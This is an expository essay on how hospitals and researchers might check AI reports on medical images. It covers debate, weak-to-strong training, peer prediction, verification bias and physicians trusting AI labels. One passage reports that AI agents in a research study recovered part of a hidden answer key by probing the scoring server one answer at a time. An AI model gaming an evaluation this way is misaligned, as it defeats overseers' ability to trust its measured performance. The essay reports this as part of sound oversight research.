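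Debate is still useful for the parts of a disputed report that someone can check. If one model reports an ulcer, its opponent can prompt it for the location. The models could also debate whether specialists would disagree about the image, which the hospital can check by asking several specialists.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two advisers work through their differences towards a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but made them slightly worse for stronger ones. This method suits questions with a hidden answer, but on a borderline image, the two models might agree on "moderate" and leave the judge unaware that "mild" was just as defensible.

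### Strong models with weak teachers

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this to imitate a future in which people supervise models that are more capable than they are. They trained small models on correct answers, had them label new examples and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

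(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on true answers − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and a student trained on true answers scores 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. An extra training term that rewarded confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%.

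A student can beat its teacher if it already knows things the teacher doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea of complementary knowledge to explain how a student that scores 60% could learn from a teacher that scores 70% and reach 75%. But Burns and colleagues found that students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Results were worst when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is the task closest to a medical dispute because the "true answers" were themselves people's opinions.

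Later results depend heavily on the setting. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the data change, as they could when a hospital buys a new endoscope, the basic method fails and the student often ends up worse than its teachers. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports much better results from a filter that predicts which of the teacher's labels are correct and discards the rest. Students trained on the remaining labels did about as well as students trained on true answers. The tests used multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, all of which have definite answers that make a label right or wrong.

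Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, let AI agents look for better training methods. Two researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but when the team tried another top method on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

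The agents never saw the answer key, but a server used it to score their submissions. Some agents recovered part of the key from the scores by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Suppose a hospital used this approach to grade colitis and treated one panel's majority grades as the true answers. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned where that panel divides "mild" from "moderate", and it could score lower against another panel's grades. Burns and colleagues want a student to disagree with its teacher when the teacher is wrong, but on a borderline image nobody can tell whether a student that disagrees has corrected a mistake or adopted a different cut-off.

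### Checks that need no answer key

Some checks only compare a model's answers with one another, and the simplest of these look for contradictions. If a model gives an image a 70% chance of being mild or better and a 50% chance of being moderate or worse, these add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one figure is wrong whatever the bowel looks like. An evaluator can also ask the model to compare images in pairs. A model that ranks image A as worse than B, B as worse than C and C as worse than A has contradicted itself.

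Burns and colleagues list consistency among the properties that researchers may be able to measure without knowing the true answers. The agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues used consistency during training. One of the agents' methods favoured models that preferred the same answer when the order of the two was swapped, which removes a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. But a model that always grades one step too high can pass every such check, because its grades are consistent with each other.

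Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. The organiser scores each reader by how well their answer predicts another reader's.

Suppose half of all images are mild and half moderate, and two readers each recognise the right grade 80% of the time, independently. A reader who sees "moderate" should expect the other to say "moderate" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reader who sees "mild" should expect the other to say "moderate" with probability 0.32. The organiser turns each reader's answer into the matching forecast of the other's answer and applies the Brier penalty, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the other reader is honest, the expected penalty is 0.22 for an honest answer and 0.35 for a dishonest one.

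But if both readers say "moderate" every time without looking at the image, the penalty falls to 0.10. Later versions prevent this by subtracting how often the readers agree on different images from how often they agree on the same image. Readers who always say "moderate" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score 0. Honest readers agree 68% of the time on the same image and 50% on different ones, so they score 0.18.

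Even the improved version can't distinguish inflammation from something else that all the readers respond to. If two models both grade images by how red the lighting is, their grades will match much more often when they grade the same image than when they grade different ones, and both models will earn a high score. A third model that graded the inflammation correctly would be penalized for disagreeing with them.

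Evaluators can also predict which cases will divide experts. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, using photographs of the retina. Doctors had graded the photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. For more than 20% of the images, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

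One measure of disagreement was the probability that two randomly chosen grades for the same image would differ. The best models predicted which images had high disagreement with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.78, meaning that they would score a high-disagreement image above a low-disagreement one about 78% of the time.

Raghu and colleagues got better results by training a model to predict disagreement directly than by training it to predict grades and measuring how spread out its predictions were. The doctors knew the patients' histories, which the model didn't. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their histories lead every doctor to grade one "mild" and the other "moderate". A model trained to predict grades will answer 50–50 for both, as if the doctors disagreed, but a model trained to predict disagreement can learn that the doctors agree about each patient.

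The models also did well on a separate set of images that three doctors had discussed and graded by consensus. The models' ranking of the images by how far individual doctors' grades strayed from the consensus was about as accurate as a ranking based on five doctors' grades. This makes them useful for deciding which patients need a second opinion, although an image on which every doctor makes the same mistake will look like an easy case.

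All these checks miss errors that everyone shares, because they compare opinions only with other opinions. If five readers are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, all five will be wrong on about 3 images in 10,000. If 5% of images mislead everybody, as some of the skin photographs seemed to, all five will be wrong on at least 500 in 10,000. Their agreement looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the group.

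### Waiting for the outcome

Evidence that bears on a disagreement between experts often arrives later. A surgeon may remove a suspicious growth, which lets a pathologist examine all of it instead of a small sample. A second CT scan can show whether a lung nodule has grown. If a patient's colitis gets worse, that may show that a treatment was too weak, although it won't settle whether the first image was "moderate".

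Doctors follow up some patients more than others, which causes verification bias. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. It flags 80 of the patients with cancer and 90 of the 900 without it. Doctors then biopsy everyone the model flagged but only a random tenth of the others. The biopsies of unflagged patients find two of the 20 cancers the model missed.

| | All 1,000 patients | Patients who had a biopsy |
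|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the model flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 82 (98%) |
| Healthy patients whom the model cleared | 810 of 900 (90%) | 81 of 171 (47%) |

An evaluator who counted only the biopsies would think the model almost never missed a cancer and falsely flagged about half of the healthy patients. Counting each unflagged patient who was biopsied as ten patients recovers the true figures, but this correction depends on a few cases. If the random tenth had happened to include four missed cancers instead of two, the corrected detection rate would have been 67%.

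Multiplying by ten also requires that the unflagged patients be chosen for biopsy at random. If doctors had chosen the ones who worried them most, those patients would have had cancer more often than the rest, and multiplying by ten would overstate how many cancers the model missed. If doctors never follow up unflagged patients, no correction can recover the number of missed cancers. A hospital that wants to learn from outcomes therefore has to follow up some patients whom neither the model nor the doctors suspect. For these patients, a later scan may be easier to justify than a biopsy.

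### Doctors who trusted the wrong label

Even when outcomes are immediate, doctors may not learn from them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

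The labels were meaningless, because the treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without treatment | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
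| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians' decisions helped hide the mistake. In the first experiment, physicians treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 19 of 30 would recover, compared with about 14 of 30 in the other group. A physician who looked only at total recoveries would have thought the labels were right. To notice the error, physicians had to compare treated patients across the two groups.

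In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so physicians had little chance to notice that patients recovered just as often without the drug. This resembles verification bias, because the AI's label influenced which evidence the physicians collected.

The task was artificial, because doctors normally know something about the disease and can consult colleagues. The physicians also had no reason at first to doubt the labels. Every participant saw labels attributed to an AI, so the experiments can't show whether a human colleague's labels would have been as persuasive. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. In the first of the new experiments, physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on whom they treated, so telling doctors to be more sceptical may not be enough.

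*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a trial that also suggests training alone won't solve the problem. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but those who received error-prone AI advice scored 76%, compared with 90% in the control group.

### Recording the doctor's answer first

A hospital can ask the doctor to record an answer before showing the AI's answer. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used this order in a survey experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians made decisions about patients with a possible urinary tract infection, then received a diagnostic signal and decided again. Researchers can compare the two answers to see how much each physician's decision changed.

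The doctor's first answer also helps test the AI. If a doctor sees "moderate" on the screen and then agrees, the agreement may only show that the doctor followed the AI. If the doctor had already written "moderate", the agreement is independent evidence, apart from any habits that the doctor and the model share. A hospital could also count how often doctors switched to the AI's answer and, where a biopsy or later scan settles the question, check whether the switch was an improvement.

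It is less clear that doctors make better decisions when they record an answer before seeing the AI's. Vinas and colleagues always showed the AI's label first and mention the opposite order only as an alternative. A doctor who has written down an answer may be reluctant to change it, even when the AI is right. An extra reading also takes time, and busy doctors may enter a careless first answer because they know the AI's is coming.

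There may be a legal risk as well. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors expect a lawyer to compare their first answer with the AI's, they may be tempted to record whatever they think the AI will say. A hospital could reduce this pressure by collecting independent readings for quality control from doctors who aren't treating the patient.

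### A review of 1,000 reports

These methods can be combined. Suppose a hospital wants to check 1,000 AI reports on images of the bowel. Each report grades the inflammation, lists findings and may say how certain the grade is. The hospital proceeds as follows:

1. Two specialists read each image independently, without seeing the AI's report. They agree on 800 images and split on 200.
2. Where they agree, a reviewer marks any grade or finding that contradicts their reading as an error.
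3. Where they split, a reviewer accepts either grade but checks that the findings are visible and that the report doesn't overstate its certainty.
4. Two more specialists examine the 100 reports on which a mistake could do the most harm, such as a missed cancer, whether or not the first two agreed. They also use a biopsy or later scan if one exists.

The number of errors found depends on some assumptions, which are illustrative:

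- Of the 800 reports on agreed images, 120 contain an error. In 20 of these, both specialists made the same mistake as the AI, so the reviewer can't see it. The reviewer finds 90 of the other 100.
- Of the 200 reports on split images, 40 contain an invented finding or a false claim of certainty, and the reviewer finds 30.
- The 100 high-harm reports contain a tenth of each kind of error. The extra specialists find everything the reviewers overlooked there, but a biopsy or scan reveals only half of the shared mistakes.

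| Step | Reviews | Errors present | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent readings | 2,000 | | | |
| Strict check where specialists agree | 800 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Check of evidence and certainty where they split | 200 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Extra specialists for high-harm reports | 200 | 4 of the 40 missed so far | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 3,200 | 160 | 123 | 37 |

Of the 37 missed errors, 19 are mistakes that the specialists shared with the AI. The hospital could hire more reviewers and still not find these. It could estimate how common they are by arranging later scans for 100 randomly chosen agreed cases. If the scans can reveal such mistakes, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one of the 20.

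Three of the four errors that reach the last step are on images where the first two specialists agreed. A hospital that asked for extra opinions only when specialists disagreed would have missed all three. Potential harm is therefore a better reason to escalate a case than disagreement alone.

A shorter procedure would have each report checked once, by a doctor who can see the AI's answer, for 1,000 reviews. In another study that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. At that rate, the doctor would find about 25 of the 160 errors. Experienced specialists would probably do better, but they would have to find more than three-quarters of the errors to match the longer procedure.

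Most of the specialists' work is in the 2,000 initial readings. The hospital could use a model like the one for retinal photographs to choose the 300 images most likely to divide specialists, and have a second specialist read only those, which would save 700 readings. With an AUC of 0.78 and scores that follow bell curves, the model would select about 125 of the 200 images that split the specialists. The other 75 would have only one reader. If the AI is equally likely to give either of the two grades, about 37 of its defensible grades on those images would count as errors.

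The least realistic assumption is that an image is undisputed whenever two specialists agree on it. Suppose instead that every disputed image divides the profession 60–40. Two specialists would disagree on only 48% of such images, so 200 observed disagreements would imply about 417 disputed images. The other 217 would be among the 800 images on which the two specialists agreed. An AI that answered like one more specialist would give a different grade from theirs on about 100 of those 217, and the strict check would wrongly mark all 100 as errors.

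The hospital can reduce this problem by getting a third independent reading before it counts a rejected report as an error. Under these assumptions, that would take about 190 more readings. The third specialist would agree with the AI on about half of the 100 disputed images, and the hospital could then accept either grade for those images.
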